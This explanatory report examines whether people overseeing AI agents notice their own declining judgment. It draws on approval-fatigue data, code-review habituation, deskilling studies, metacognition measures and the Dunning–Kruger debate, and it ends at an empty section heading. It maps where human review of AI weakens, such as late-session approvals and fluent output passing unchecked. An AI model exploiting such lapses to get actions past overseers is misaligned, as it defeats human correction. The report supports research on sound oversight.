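# Can human overseers notice their own declining judgment when working with AI?

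## What it means to notice a decline in one's own judgment

Human oversight of AI means that a person, the overseer, checks what an AI system produces or does and can correct or stop it. The European Union's AI Act requires this oversight for high-risk systems. Developers also rely on it for AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks, such as writing and running code, with little human direction. Oversight protects people only while the overseer's judgment stays sound. An overseer who noticed their judgment getting worse could rest, slow down or pass the work to a colleague. Long before AI agents existed, psychologists studied whether people notice such declines in themselves, and researchers have recently begun to study overseers directly.

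Suppose a software developer supervises a coding agent by reading each command before it runs and approving or refusing it. By evening, the developer has reviewed a few hundred commands, nearly all of them harmless. The agent then proposes a command that would delete the wrong files, and the developer approves it, though they would have refused it that morning.

Judgment declines when a person becomes less accurate than they were earlier. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains why the company replaced most permission prompts in its coding agent with an automated check. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, most of which are probably safe. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers replaced one ordinary prompt per session with a plainly dangerous command. Testers who saw the command early in a session blocked it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5%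 for those who saw it after 50 or more prompts. This difference suggests decline, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the experiment couldn't compare anyone's accuracy with their own earlier accuracy. The figures also don't show whether testers felt themselves becoming less careful.

### Four causes of decline

Several things could have gone wrong with the developer, and they work at different speeds.

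Fatigue is the familiar form of decline. A tired person has less attention to give, and rest largely restores it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) lists four conditions for effective oversight: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to see the risk, fitting intentions and self-control. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan et al., 2025) illustrates self-control with an overseer who is not fatigued or drunk. Tiredness at least comes with a feeling, but feeling sleepy is different from judging one's own performance. For that reason, *The impact of sleep loss on performance monitoring and error-monitoring* (Boardman, Porcheret et al., 2021) leaves studies of sleepiness ratings out of its review.

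An overseer can also stop looking closely without being tired. After a long run of good outputs, careful reading rarely finds a problem, and people do less of it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which users who face repeated prompts stop attending to what they approve. Despite the name, this is more a change in effort than tiredness. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, found a similar pattern among 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents. Reviewers approved 27.9% of the code in the earliest tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the latest tenth, while their comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same repositories fell over the same months, so general leniency does not explain the rise.

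People sometimes know that they are checking less. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular AI users for *Looks Fine to Me*. One called checking less "more of a discipline problem" than a problem of awareness. Another said that when busy, "I might not even realize" it. A third noticed the lapse only after the AI had cited an article that did not exist.

Loss of skill is slower. People who let an AI system do a task for months may get worse at the task, and therefore at judging the system's work. The evidence so far is thin and mixed. The October 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* found one direct study, by Budzyń and colleagues, of 19 experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies in Poland. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) in 28.4% of cases in the three months before their centres introduced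 AI detection, and 22.4% in the three months after. A change in patients or season could account for some of that drop. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after a period with AI and saw no such loss. The experienced doctors among them found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before and 27.2% after.

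Finally, the AI system can shift the overseer's own standard toward the system's. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) showed in experiments with 1,401 participants that biased AI systems made people's own judgments more biased, often without the participants realising how much. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) found in experiments that people picked up an AI model's systematic mistake and repeated it when they worked alone, though a warning about AI errors reduced this. This cause looks especially hard for overseers to notice in themselves, because the system's output will pass when they check it against a standard that has moved toward the system's.

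In practice the causes mix. Anthropic's drop from 17% to 5% could reflect tired testers, testers who had stopped reading, or both. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists over-trust, decision fatigue, disengagement and loss of skill as distinct ways in which scrutiny weakens, and warns that this can happen unnoticed long before overseers miss any particular failure. Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that the work of oversight itself erodes the abilities it requires. Their position paper draws on other people's research, and how much each cause affects overseers of AI agents is still largely unmeasured.

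### A single error, a low level, a change

Psychologists call thinking about one's own thinking metacognition. The part that matters for overseers is self-monitoring, which means judging one's own performance during or after a task. An overseer who self-monitors might notice a single error ("I should not have approved that one") or a low level of performance ("I am getting a lot of these wrong"). Noticing a decline also requires comparing current performance with past performance ("I am getting more of these wrong than I did this morning").

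Inferring one of these from another is easy but usually a mistake. Suppose an overseer makes 15 errors in the morning and 30 in the evening, and goes back and corrects three in each session. That leaves 12 unnoticed errors in the morning and 27 in the evening, but the overseer could not tell this from the corrections.

An overseer can also notice a change in their accuracy without knowing its level, and vice versa. Suppose an overseer's accuracy falls from 85% in the morning to 70% in the evening. If they always guess ten points too high, they will estimate 95% and then 80%, which correctly captures the 15-point drop even though both estimates are wrong. A colleague with the same decline who estimates 70% all day will be right in the evening without having noticed any change.

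Research on people supports this distinction. Boardman and colleagues reviewed 28 studies of sleep loss and found that sleep-deprived people typically gave more cautious estimates of their performance but became worse at monitoring single errors. Researchers might therefore conclude that tired people are cautious about themselves if they measured only the estimates, or the opposite if they measured only reactions to errors.

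People's estimates of their own performance can also change when their performance does not. In *Forming global estimates of self-performance from local confidence*, Rouault, Dayan and Fleming (2019) examined how people use their confidence in single decisions to estimate their overall performance. Participants rated themselves lower without feedback than with it, although they performed just as well. Overseers often work without feedback, since an error they approve may be discovered weeks later or never. So an overseer's feeling that their work has become worse is not enough to show that it has.

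*Reliable, rapid, and remote measurement of metacognitive bias* found that, in a large sample, people's overall self-evaluations had almost no correlation with their accuracy (r = 0.03), although their confidence in single answers did track it. This is weak evidence that people evaluate themselves poorly, because the task adjusted its difficulty to keep everyone's accuracy nearly equal, and a correlation is hard to detect when accuracy varies so little.

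### Calibration, bias, sensitivity and efficiency

Researchers usually study self-monitoring by asking people after each answer how confident they are. Calibration is how closely that confidence matches their accuracy. If a person is perfectly calibrated, 80% of the answers they give with 80% confidence are right. Calibration can only be checked this way if people state their confidence as a probability, because a rating of "4 out of 5" doesn't specify what share of the answers should be right.

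*How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) distinguishes three quantities that researchers often confuse. Metacognitive bias is a tendency to report high or low confidence, whether or not the answers are right. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well a person's confidence distinguishes their right answers from their wrong ones. Someone can be very sure of every answer and have no sensitivity. Metacognitive efficiency is a person's sensitivity relative to the level expected from their performance on the task.

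That last idea needs signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people tell two states of the world apart on noisy evidence. Its basic measure, d′ (read "d-prime"), captures how well someone separates, say, defective outputs from sound ones, regardless of any leaning toward rejecting or approving. The formula is

d′ = z(share of defective outputs rejected) − z(share of sound outputs rejected),

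where z turns a proportion into a distance on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations. A person who guesses has a d′ of zero.

The companion measure, meta-d′, is calculated from the confidence ratings. It is the d′ that someone with ideal self-monitoring would need for their ratings to separate right decisions from wrong ones as well as this person's do. Efficiency is meta-d′ divided by d′. An efficiency of 1 means the person's confidence ratings reflect all the evidence that went into the decisions, and 0.7 means 30% of that evidence is lost.

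### One reviewer, morning and evening

Suppose a reviewer judges 100 outputs in the morning and 100 in the evening. Each batch has 40 defective outputs, far more than in real work, to keep the arithmetic simple. In the morning the reviewer rejects 34 of the 40 defective outputs and approves 51 of the 60 sound ones, for 85 correct verdicts. In the evening the reviewer rejects 28 defective outputs and approves 42 sound ones, for 70 correct verdicts. The morning d′ is z(0.85) − z(0.15) = 1.036 + 1.036, or 2.07. The evening d′ is z(0.70) − z(0.30) = 0.524 + 0.524, or 1.05.

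After each verdict, the reviewer rates their confidence at either 95% or 70%. In both sessions they give 60 verdicts the higher rating and 40 the lower, so their average confidence is 85% each time. The table shows two versions of the evening session. Its meta-d′ values are based on the assumption that the ratings work the same way for approvals and rejections.

| | Morning | Evening, version A | Evening, version B |
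|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 85 | 70 | 70 |
| Average confidence | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Verdicts rated 95% | 57 right, 3 wrong | 47 right, 13 wrong | 42 right, 18 wrong |
| Verdicts rated 70% | 28 right, 12 wrong | 23 right, 17 wrong | 28 right, 12 wrong |
| Average confidence minus accuracy | 0 points | 15 points | 15 points |
| d′ | 2.07 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| meta-d′ | 2.04 | 1.06 | 0 |
| Efficiency | about 1 | about 1 | 0 |

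In the morning, the reviewer is perfectly calibrated. Judgments made with 95% confidence are right 57 times out of 60, and those made with 70% confidence are right 28 times out of 40. By evening, accuracy has dropped by 15 points and average confidence has not changed, so the reviewer is overconfident by 15 points in both versions. An employer who had only average accuracy and average confidence could see this overconfidence but could not tell the two versions apart.

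Yet the reviewer in version A still has a sense of which verdicts are shaky, while the reviewer in version B does not. A colleague who rechecked the 40 verdicts with the lower rating would find 17 of the 30 errors in version A but only 12 in version B, no better than picking 40 verdicts at random. The version A reviewer has kept all the insight that the weaker evening performance allows, but has not lowered the ratings overall to match the decline.

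Version A also shows why efficiency is worth measuring. Sensitivity, as measured by meta-d′, has fallen by about half since the morning, but the whole fall comes from the poorer verdicts, so it doesn't indicate a loss of self-knowledge. Simple correlations between confidence and accuracy also vary with the quality of the verdicts, and *The future of metacognition research* notes that they shift with bias as well.

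A different reviewer with the same accuracy might give every verdict a confidence rating of 85% in the morning and 70% in the evening. This reviewer is perfectly calibrated in both sessions and has registered the decline exactly. Yet meta-d′ is zero in both, because the ratings within a session never mark one verdict as more doubtful than another. A reviewer's sensitivity, whether high or low, therefore doesn't establish whether they would notice their judgment getting worse.

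Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures on six large datasets from human participants. Meta-d′ rose strongly as tasks became easier. Dividing it by d′, which gives metacognitive efficiency, removed most of that dependence but slightly overcorrected. Low reliability across days was a bigger problem. When the same people were tested on different days, efficiency computed from 100 judgments had a reliability of only 0.23, where 1 would be perfect, and using 400 judgments raised it only to 0.42. A change in one reviewer's efficiency from morning to evening could therefore easily be noise.

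Average confidence, by contrast, had a reliability above 0.86. People seem to have a habitual level of confidence that changes little from day to day. The steady 85% in the example could be such a habit, although Rahnev did not test whether habitual confidence persists when performance drops.

### What each kind of study can show

Theory can show limits on what a person could know. In the simplest case, described by Fleming and Lau, someone who performs at chance cannot tell their right answers from their wrong ones, because the right ones are lucky guesses. They might still know that they are guessing, but only observation can settle whether people in this position know that.

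Studies that compare people show who misjudges their own level. The best-known explanation of their results, the dual-burden account, is that people who lack a skill also lack the means to see that they lack it. These studies mostly rely on one overall self-rating per person. Like the reviewer's average, that rating cannot separate people who don't see their weakness from people who are reluctant to give themselves a low mark. The studies also compare weak performers with strong ones, so they don't measure decline in anyone.

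The most direct evidence about change within a person comes from experiments that impair volunteers, for instance by keeping them awake, and compare each volunteer's performance and self-estimates with a rested baseline. But the volunteers know they have not slept, and they can lower their estimates for that reason alone, without sensing anything about their answers. An overseer whose attention has drifted or whose standard has shifted has no such cue.

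In experiments with AI systems, researchers can plant known errors and record exactly which ones people miss. These can include silent defects, which are errors that pass the visible checks. Participants in a study by Dissanayake and colleagues often missed silent defects while highly confident. Such experiments are usually short, so they reveal a lapse more readily than a slow loss of skill.

Workplace data cover months of real work with real stakes, but they provide less information about who was right. Yu and colleagues had no measure of the quality of the agents' code, and the agents received updates during the period. If the code improved, more approvals and fewer comments may have been a reasonable response. Approval logs also don't record how well the reviewers thought they were doing.

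## What theory says about detecting one's own impairment

An overseer who wonders whether their judgment has got worse seems to have only that same judgment to check it with. If they use the same abilities to assess the AI's work and to assess how well they did so, damage to those abilities should impair both, and an impaired overseer might feel no different from a sound one. One version of this shared-faculties argument is the dual-burden account, which Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021), in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence*, trace to the psychologists Kruger and Dunning. The argument extends easily from people who never had a skill to people who are losing one or are too tired to use it.

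### Gaps in the shared-faculties argument

The argument is strongest when the person lacks knowledge. A developer who doesn't know that a command also deletes the backups will approve it, and a second look won't help, because they will rely on the same faulty knowledge.

Slips are easier to notice than errors of judgment. Someone who means to click "refuse" but clicks "approve" often realises it at once, because the intention was sound and only the action went wrong. People doing simple laboratory tasks catch many of their own slips, and brain recordings show a distinct response around the moment of the error.

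People's ability to monitor their own performance can also weaken without disappearing, and a mathematical model by Jansen and colleagues helps show what happens in between. In the model, a person estimates their own ability by combining their prior belief about it with their impressions of which answers were right. A parameter, ε, is the probability that such an impression is mistaken. At ε = 0 the person always knows whether an answer was right, and at ε = 0.5 their impressions are no better than a coin toss. As ε rises, people's estimates of their ability become more alike, whatever their actual scores, because they rely more on their prior beliefs.

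Jansen and colleagues modelled differences between people, but the same reasoning applies to decline within one person. An overseer's prior belief about their own ability comes from earlier work, when their judgment may have been better. If they gradually lose their sense of which verdicts are right, they may feel no new doubt and keep reporting their usual level of confidence.

However, an overseer can revise that belief without any insight into their verdicts. Someone who has been reviewing code for eleven hours can infer that they are probably less accurate than they were in the morning, as they would about a colleague. This is the simplest reply to the shared-faculties argument, and it seems right. But the inference doesn't tell the overseer which verdicts are wrong, and they can make it only if they know a relevant fact, such as how long they have been working, and think to use it.

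### Confidence as a reading of cues

The shared-faculties argument also assumes that a healthy mind can inspect its own accuracy. Most psychologists who study confidence doubt this. *The subjective confidence in one's knowledge and judgements* (Koriat, 2012) contrasts three accounts of the source of confidence. On the direct-access account, people directly sense the strength of what they know. On the information-based account, they weigh reasons, including beliefs about their own competence. On the experience-based account, they rely on cues from doing the task, such as how quickly an answer came or how much conflict they felt in choosing it.

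Koriat's own view combines the last two. People weigh information when they choose an answer, but they then judge their confidence mostly by how quickly and easily they chose, without going back over the information.

People are more confident in answers that come to them quickly, whether or not those answers are right. Koriat (2008) describes an experiment by Kelley and Lindsay in which showing people answers in advance made the answers come to mind faster and raised confidence in them. Koriat and colleagues asked people to list either one or four reasons for an answer, and those who had to list four were less confident. Four reasons are presumably better support than one, but they are harder to think of. Ease can mislead people even after a warning. *Perceptual Fluency Affects Judgments of Learning Non-analytically and Analytically* recounts a study in which participants expected to remember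 words in large print better, even though the researchers had told them, correctly, that print size made no difference.

Confidence still has some value. Things people have learned well come to mind faster, so speed is usually a fair guide to accuracy, and Koriat thinks that experiments designed to mislead people have given too pessimistic a picture. But speed is a useful guide only while it goes together with accuracy. The review *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise* describes very difficult questions on which the most common answer is wrong and more confident answers are less likely to be correct.

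*The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence* (Koriat, 2012) proposes that a person facing a two-way choice samples several considerations that come to mind, and is more confident the more consistently those considerations favour one answer. *Subjective Confidence as a Monitor of the Replicability of the Response* goes further, arguing that confidence tracks how reliably someone would make the same choice, and tracks accuracy only indirectly. If so, when an overseer's standard has moved toward the AI system's, the considerations that come to mind may all favour the same wrong answer, and their agreement would make the overseer feel confident in it.

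### Why people may not use what they know about decline

Cue theories also apply to overseers who could infer their own decline from how long they have been working. *Monitoring One's Own Knowledge During Study* (Koriat, 1997) sorts the cues for predicting one's memory into features of the material, conditions of learning, and internal signals such as ease. In four experiments, people took account of how hard the material was but gave too little weight to conditions such as how often or how long they had studied it. Hours worked is a similar condition, so overseers may give it too little weight as well.

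In *Predicting One's Own Forgetting*, Koriat, Bjork and colleagues (2004) had 60 students study 60 word pairs and rate their chance of recalling each one. A third knew that the test would follow immediately, a third that it would come the next day, and a third that it would come after a week. Actual recall fell from 53% in the immediate group to 18% in the week group, but the average prediction was 52% in the first and 54% in the second. Students' estimates of the total number of words they would recall didn't decline either.

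The students completely missed the large change in their overall recall, but they could still tell which pairs they were more likely to remember. The correlation between their predictions and recall was 0.67 for the immediate test and 0.70 after a week.

The students surely knew that people forget. When Koriat and colleagues asked participants to estimate recall at several intervals side by side, the estimates closely matched the real decline. Participants also took the interval into account when asked how many words they would forget instead of how many they would remember. Kornell and Bjork (2009) found the same gap for improvement. Across 12 experiments, participants predicted little benefit from repeated study, though when asked directly they said that studying helps. The parallel is imperfect, because these participants were predicting future memory and an overseer has to judge their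 present accuracy. Still, it suggests that asking "How sure are you about this approval?" may not prompt overseers to use what they know about long shifts, while asking "How does your accuracy now compare with this morning?" might.

### What fluent AI output takes away

Difficulty following an explanation is a useful warning. A reviewer who struggles with a colleague's clumsy explanation may doubt it, or at least slow down. Generative AI writes smoothly whether or not the content is sound, so reviewers of its work may not get this warning.

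*Beyond "Made with AI"* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a user study in which 81 people rated polished academic summaries from 0 (fabricated) to 10 (factual). Some summaries were accurate, while others contained inventions such as a fictional "Hua Dynasty". Without any label or evidence display, participants rated the fabrications 6.28 on average and the accurate text 5.78, a difference that could easily be chance. One participant reported judging by how the text "was worded and flowed". The study excluded people who said they were experts on the topics.

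The study shows that readers can fail to spot fluent falsehoods, but it doesn't isolate fluency as the reason, because it included no clumsy summaries for comparison. In the condition without labels, the accurate summary was about quantum computing and the fabricated ones were about silk and matcha, so differences between topics could have hidden some ability to tell true from false.

*A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026) describes a recurring suggestion in the literature that fluent, instant AI answers reduce the sense of difficulty that normally prompts people to monitor themselves. The mechanism is plausible, but the direct evidence for it is limited. Only 21 of the review's 584 empirical papers concerned AI. The review also collected only negative effects, by design, and did not grade the quality of the studies.

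Overseers may also lose a cue to how hard they find a problem. *Response generation, not response execution, influences feelings of rightness in reasoning* discusses "answer fluency", the ease with which a person generates an answer. Someone who solves a problem alone notices how hard it is as they work. An overseer who reads a finished solution doesn't get that information, and the ease of reading is a poor substitute for it. This could be one reason why access to AI help sometimes raises people's confidence more than their accuracy.

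The overseer's speed can mislead them in the same way. *Progressing the Development of a Collaborative Metareasoning Framework* notes that people in experiments tend to be more confident when they respond faster. An overseer who starts to skim will reach verdicts sooner, and if the same pattern holds in oversight, skimming could make them more confident. Tiredness that makes an overseer slow and hesitant should lower their confidence, giving them a better chance than the skimming overseer of noticing that something is wrong.

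### One reading of the evidence or two

Cue theories describe what people base their confidence on, while computational models address how closely the process that produces confidence is tied to the process that makes the decision. *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* (Fleming and Daw, 2017) compares three kinds of model, all of which treat confidence as the person's estimate of the probability that their choice was correct.

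In a first-order model, a single internal reading of the evidence determines both the overseer's choice and their confidence in it. Suppose positive readings favour approving an output and negative readings favour rejecting it. The overseer follows the sign of the reading and is more confident the further it is from zero. Since they always choose the side that looks more likely, their confidence can't fall below 50%, so even when they feel unsure, they can't think a verdict was probably wrong.

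In a postdecisional model, confidence also depends on evidence that arrives after the choice. For example, the developer approves a command, keeps reading, and sees that the folder name is wrong. The developer's confidence in the approval can then drop below 50%, which amounts to detecting an error.

A second-order model has two noisy, partly correlated readings, one for the decision and one for confidence. To judge whether the decision was right, the person combines the confidence reading with the decision itself and their beliefs about how noisy both readings are. Mathematically, this is the same as judging someone else's decision. In Fleming and Daw's simulations, the model detected the most errors when the confidence reading was precise and only weakly correlated with the decision reading. When the two readings had equal noise and a correlation of 1, which corresponds to the shared-faculties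 argument, the model became first-order and detected no errors.

People do detect their own errors, so the simplest first-order model is incomplete. Some evidence supports the second-order model in particular. It makes the unusual prediction that making a choice gives people information about their own accuracy, and *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* reports two experiments in which metacognitive efficiency rose when people could use information about their own action. *The construction of confidence in a perceptual decision* cites studies in which damage to the prefrontal cortex, or magnetic stimulation that disrupted it, impaired people's ability to judge their confidence but left their performance intact. As the evidence gets stronger, confidence typically rises when people are right and falls when they are wrong, but all three models reproduce this pattern,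 so it doesn't help to choose between them.

An overseer whose judgment is impaired may still notice, because judging and monitoring one's judgment rely on partly separate processes. But a night without sleep affects the whole brain, and the second-order model allows the readings behind a decision and behind confidence in it to become noisier together. The prefrontal findings suggest that monitoring can fail while the work is still sound.

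People's confidence can also be wrong because they misjudge how noisy their own judgment is. Fleming and Daw kept a simulated person's actual noise fixed and changed only what the person believed about it. This was enough to produce overconfidence or underconfidence. An overseer who becomes noisier during the day but still assumes the morning's precision has the same mismatch between actual and believed noise.

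### Two declines of the same size

A hypothetical example shows how much the cause of a decline can matter. An overseer judges outputs, half of them sound and half defective. Each output produces a reading x, normally distributed with mean +1 for sound outputs and −1 for defective ones, and with a standard deviation (the noise) of 1. The overseer approves when x is positive and rejects when x is negative.

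Under these conditions, the odds that an output is sound are e^(2x) to 1. The probability that the verdict is correct is therefore

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−2|x|)).

An overseer who uses this formula is perfectly calibrated, with accuracy and average confidence both at about 84%. Now suppose their judgment declines without their knowing, so they keep using the same formula. In one version the noise doubles to 2, and in the other the signal halves, so the means become +0.5 and −0.5.

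| | Before | Noise doubles | Signal halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 84% | 69% | 69% |
| Average confidence | 84% | 88% | 80% |
| Average confidence in wrong verdicts | 71% | 84% | 74% |
| Average confidence if the overseer adjusted fully | 84% | 69% | 69% |

Accuracy falls by 15 points whether the noise doubles or the signal weakens. When the noise doubles, the overseer becomes more confident, and feels as sure of their wrong verdicts as they did of their average verdict before. This happens because extra noise pushes readings further from zero in both directions, and the overseer mistakes distance from zero for strong evidence. A weaker signal brings readings closer to zero, so the overseer feels less sure, but their confidence falls by less than five points, about a third of the drop in accuracy.

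So whether overseers feel a decline depends on its cause, and a decline can even feel like an improvement. It is less clear which version resembles which real impairment, and the following pairings are guesses. An overseer who skims may take in fewer relevant details, which would act like a weaker signal. A tired overseer who weighs the same details differently from one minute to the next may be closer to the noisy case. A real decline could easily involve both.

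Suppose the overseer's standard shifts because the AI system's influence adds 1 to every reading, making every output look sounder than it is. Half the defective outputs now pass, compared with 16% before. Accuracy falls to 74%, but average confidence rises slightly, to 86%, so the overseer would have no reason to suspect a problem from how their verdicts feel.

Experiments suggest that the noisy case also occurs in real decisions. In *The influence of evidence volatility on choice, reaction time and confidence*, Zylberberg, Fetsch and Shadlen (2016) added noise to moving patterns that humans and monkeys had to judge. With the added noise, both decided faster and more confidently, as the researchers' model had predicted, even though such noise should make decisions less accurate.

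Herce Castañón, Moran and colleagues (2019), in *Human noise blindness drives suboptimal cognitive inference*, compared two sources of difficulty within one task. Participants judged the average tilt of eight striped patches. The researchers made this harder either by fading the patches, which made each one harder to see, or by varying their tilts, which made them harder to combine. Each change lowered accuracy by about 12 points. Participants allowed for the fading but were markedly overconfident when the tilts varied. When they had the option to skip a trial, they also skipped less often with varied tilts than with faded patches. This happened even though they learned after every choice whether it was correct.

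In a version with confidence ratings, people were somewhat less sure when the tilts varied than in the easiest condition. Once the researchers accounted for response time, the variability itself had no effect on confidence, so responding more slowly was the only cue that made people less sure.

Herce Castañón and colleagues conclude that people are blind to noise that arises when their own minds combine information. *Human-like dissociations between confidence and accuracy in convolutional neural networks* offers another explanation that requires no special blindness, in which the images increase both the strength and the variability of the internal signal. On either account, confidence can stay high while accuracy falls. A bigger limitation for this report is that the experimenters changed the images and not the state of the people viewing them, so the results don't show whether tiredness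 or boredom adds the kind of noise that people overlook.

### Why even ideal monitoring gets weaker

An overseer might avoid all these problems, know exactly how noisy their judgment has become, and adjust their confidence to match. Their doubts would still become a poorer guide to their errors because, as Fleming and Lau explain, performance on a task limits metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well a person's confidence distinguishes their correct judgments from their wrong ones.

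The constructed example shows why. When the signal is strong relative to the noise, the noise must be unusually large to push a reading across zero and produce a wrong verdict. Most wrong readings therefore land just past zero, where confidence is low, so errors tend to come with doubt. As performance falls, less noise is enough to cause an error, and more of the wrong readings land well past zero, where confidence is higher. Confidence then becomes less useful for telling wrong verdicts from right ones.

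This happens to the same extent whether the noise doubles or the signal halves, because the signal-to-noise ratio is the same in both cases. In both, the overseer ranks their verdicts from most to least doubtful as well as the evidence allows, so metacognitive efficiency is 1, even if confidence has risen in one case and fallen in the other.

This loss makes rechecking less effective. Suppose a colleague rechecks the 20% of verdicts the overseer is least confident about and recognises every error among them. If the overseer is 84% accurate, the colleague would catch about half of all errors, leaving about 8 per 100 verdicts. At 69% accuracy, there would be about twice as many errors and the colleague would catch about 30% of them, leaving about 22 per 100 verdicts.

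## The Dunning–Kruger effect and its statistical critics

If people need the same skill to do a task and to judge how well they did it, the least skilled should also be the worst at judging their performance. Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, tested this prediction on Cornell University students and found that the lowest scorers overestimated themselves the most. Writers use "the Dunning–Kruger effect" for both this finding and the psychologists' explanation of it, which has confused the dispute that followed. To keep them separate, this section calls the finding the Dunning–Kruger pattern and the explanation the dual-burden account. Hardly anyone disputes the pattern, but critics argue that simple arithmetic would produce it even if weak and strong performers judged their own performance equally well.

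### What Kruger and Dunning found

To test humour, Kruger and Dunning asked 65 students to rate 30 jokes and scored each student by how closely the ratings matched those of professional comedians. In three further studies, 45 students answered logical reasoning questions, 84 answered grammar questions and 140 solved card puzzles about if-then rules. The students then ranked their own ability against their peers' on a percentile scale, where 50 is average. In all but the humour study, they also estimated how many questions they got right.

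Kruger and Dunning sorted the students into quarters by test score and compared how the students in each quarter did with how they thought they did. The table shows the bottom quarters, which had 11 to 37 students each.

| Test | Actual percentile | Percentile they gave their own ability | Correct answers | Correct answers they estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humour | 12 | 58 | – | – |
| Logic | 12 | 68 | 9.6 of 20 | 14.2 |
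| Grammar | 10 | 67 | 9.2 of 20 | 12.9 |
| Card puzzles | 13 | 55 | 0.3 of 10 | 5.5 |

The highest-scoring quarters of participants ranked themselves too low. In logic, grammar and the card puzzles, they scored between the 86th and 90th percentiles but placed their ability between the 72nd and 76th.

On the dual-burden account, those who scored in the bottom quarter couldn't recognise their own mistakes. People generally choose the answer they think is best, so if they can't see that it is wrong, they assume they did well.

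Kruger and Dunning limited their account to skills that consist of knowledge, and to people who know enough to produce some answer. Golf falls outside it because a poor golfer can see where the ball lands. Translating a Slovenian proverb does too, because most people can't think of any answer, so few imagine they could do it. Checking an AI system's work often meets both conditions, at least until a bad approval causes visible trouble.

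Two follow-up experiments tested the account more directly. Several weeks after the grammar test, students from the top and bottom quarters returned and marked five classmates' papers. The strong students' marks correlated 0.66 with the real scores, and the weak students' marks 0.37. The weak students didn't lower their self-rankings after seeing papers better than their own. The strong students raised theirs, which suggests that they had ranked themselves too low because they had overestimated their peers.

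In the card-puzzle study, a randomly chosen half of the students received about ten minutes of logic training, while the others did an unrelated task. Everyone then marked each of their own test answers right or wrong. Among the lowest-scoring quarter, trained students marked 9.3 of their 10 answers accurately, compared with 3.5 for untrained students. Trained students in this group lowered their estimate of how many they had got right from 5.3 to 1.0, while untrained students raised theirs from 5.8 to 6.3.

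The training experiment is the best evidence in the paper, because students were randomly assigned to the training. It is also the least surprising, because a student who has just learned to solve the puzzles can solve them again and see that the old answers were wrong. The bottom quarter had averaged 0.3 correct answers out of 10, probably because many of them applied a wrong rule throughout, which the training then replaced. The experiment doesn't settle whether this kind of ignorance explains the pattern on tests where weak students get half the answers right.

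### The artefact worked by hand

People selected for an extreme score on one measure tend to be less extreme on any other measure imperfectly related to it, an effect called regression to the mean. Students in the bottom quarter on a test will therefore usually rank themselves closer to the middle, whatever insight they have into their own performance.

In the extreme case, nobody has any insight, so self-rankings are unrelated to scores. Because people tend to think well of themselves, the self-rankings average the 65th percentile in every quarter of scorers. The table shows the resulting errors. Its last two columns show the errors when everyone has the same slight insight, so self-rankings rise by 0.2 points for each point of true rank.

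| Quarter by score | True average percentile | Self-ranking, no insight | Error | Self-ranking, slight insight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 12.5 | 65 | +52.5 | 57.5 | +45 |
| Second | 37.5 | 65 | +27.5 | 62.5 | +25 |
| Third | 62.5 | 65 | +2.5 | 67.5 | +5 |
| Top | 87.5 | 65 | −22.5 | 72.5 | −15 |

If people have no insight into their own rank, the bottom quarter still overestimates its rank by 52.5 points, while the top quarter underestimates by only 22.5. The top quarter looks better informed only because its true rank is closer to everyone's guess. If people have slight insight, the bottom quarter ranks itself at 57.5 and the top quarter at 72.5, close to the rankings that Cornell students gave themselves.

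Students' estimates of how many questions they got right can show the same pattern. In the logic study, the bottom quarter thought they had got 14.2 questions right on average and the top quarter thought 14.0, but the actual averages were 9.6 and 16.9. The strong students' estimates were no more informative about their scores than the weak students' were. In the grammar study, however, estimates and scores had a correlation of 0.54.

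Kruger and Dunning anticipated the objection and replied that regression alone would make the errors at the two ends about equal, whereas the bottom quarters were nearly four times as far off as the top quarters. This reply fails because a higher average self-ranking also makes the errors unequal. In the worked example, both ends would be wrong by 37.5 points if self-rankings averaged 50. Raising the average to 65 adds 15 points to the error at the bottom and subtracts 15 at the top.

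Krueger and Mueller (2002) made this argument in *Unskilled, unaware, or both* (Krueger is not the Kruger of the original study). In their replication, none of the variables they tested explained the link between low scores and inflated self-estimates. The errors were no longer asymmetric once they removed the effect of either regression to the mean or the general belief in being better than average. A post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, *Can the “Dunning-Kruger effect” be explained as a misunderstanding of regression* (2021), remarks that researchers had been publishing the point in leading journals for nearly twenty years without it being widely understood.

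If self-rankings mostly reflect a general belief, then changing that belief should change who appears to misjudge their rank. Burson, Larrick and Klayman tested this in 2006 by varying how hard a task seemed. After an easy task, everyone ranked themselves high, so the weak performers looked overconfident. After a hard one, everyone ranked themselves low, so the weak performers looked accurate and the strong ones underconfident. The Dunning–Kruger pattern has also disappeared in experiments where people answered with AI help.

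Moore and Healy, in *Trouble With Overconfidence*, report that on difficult tasks people overestimate their own performance but believe they did worse than others, while easy tasks produce the reverse. For an overseer, judging their own performance accurately matters more than knowing how they rank, because missing a third of the defects is no safer when colleagues miss half.

### Correcting for luck

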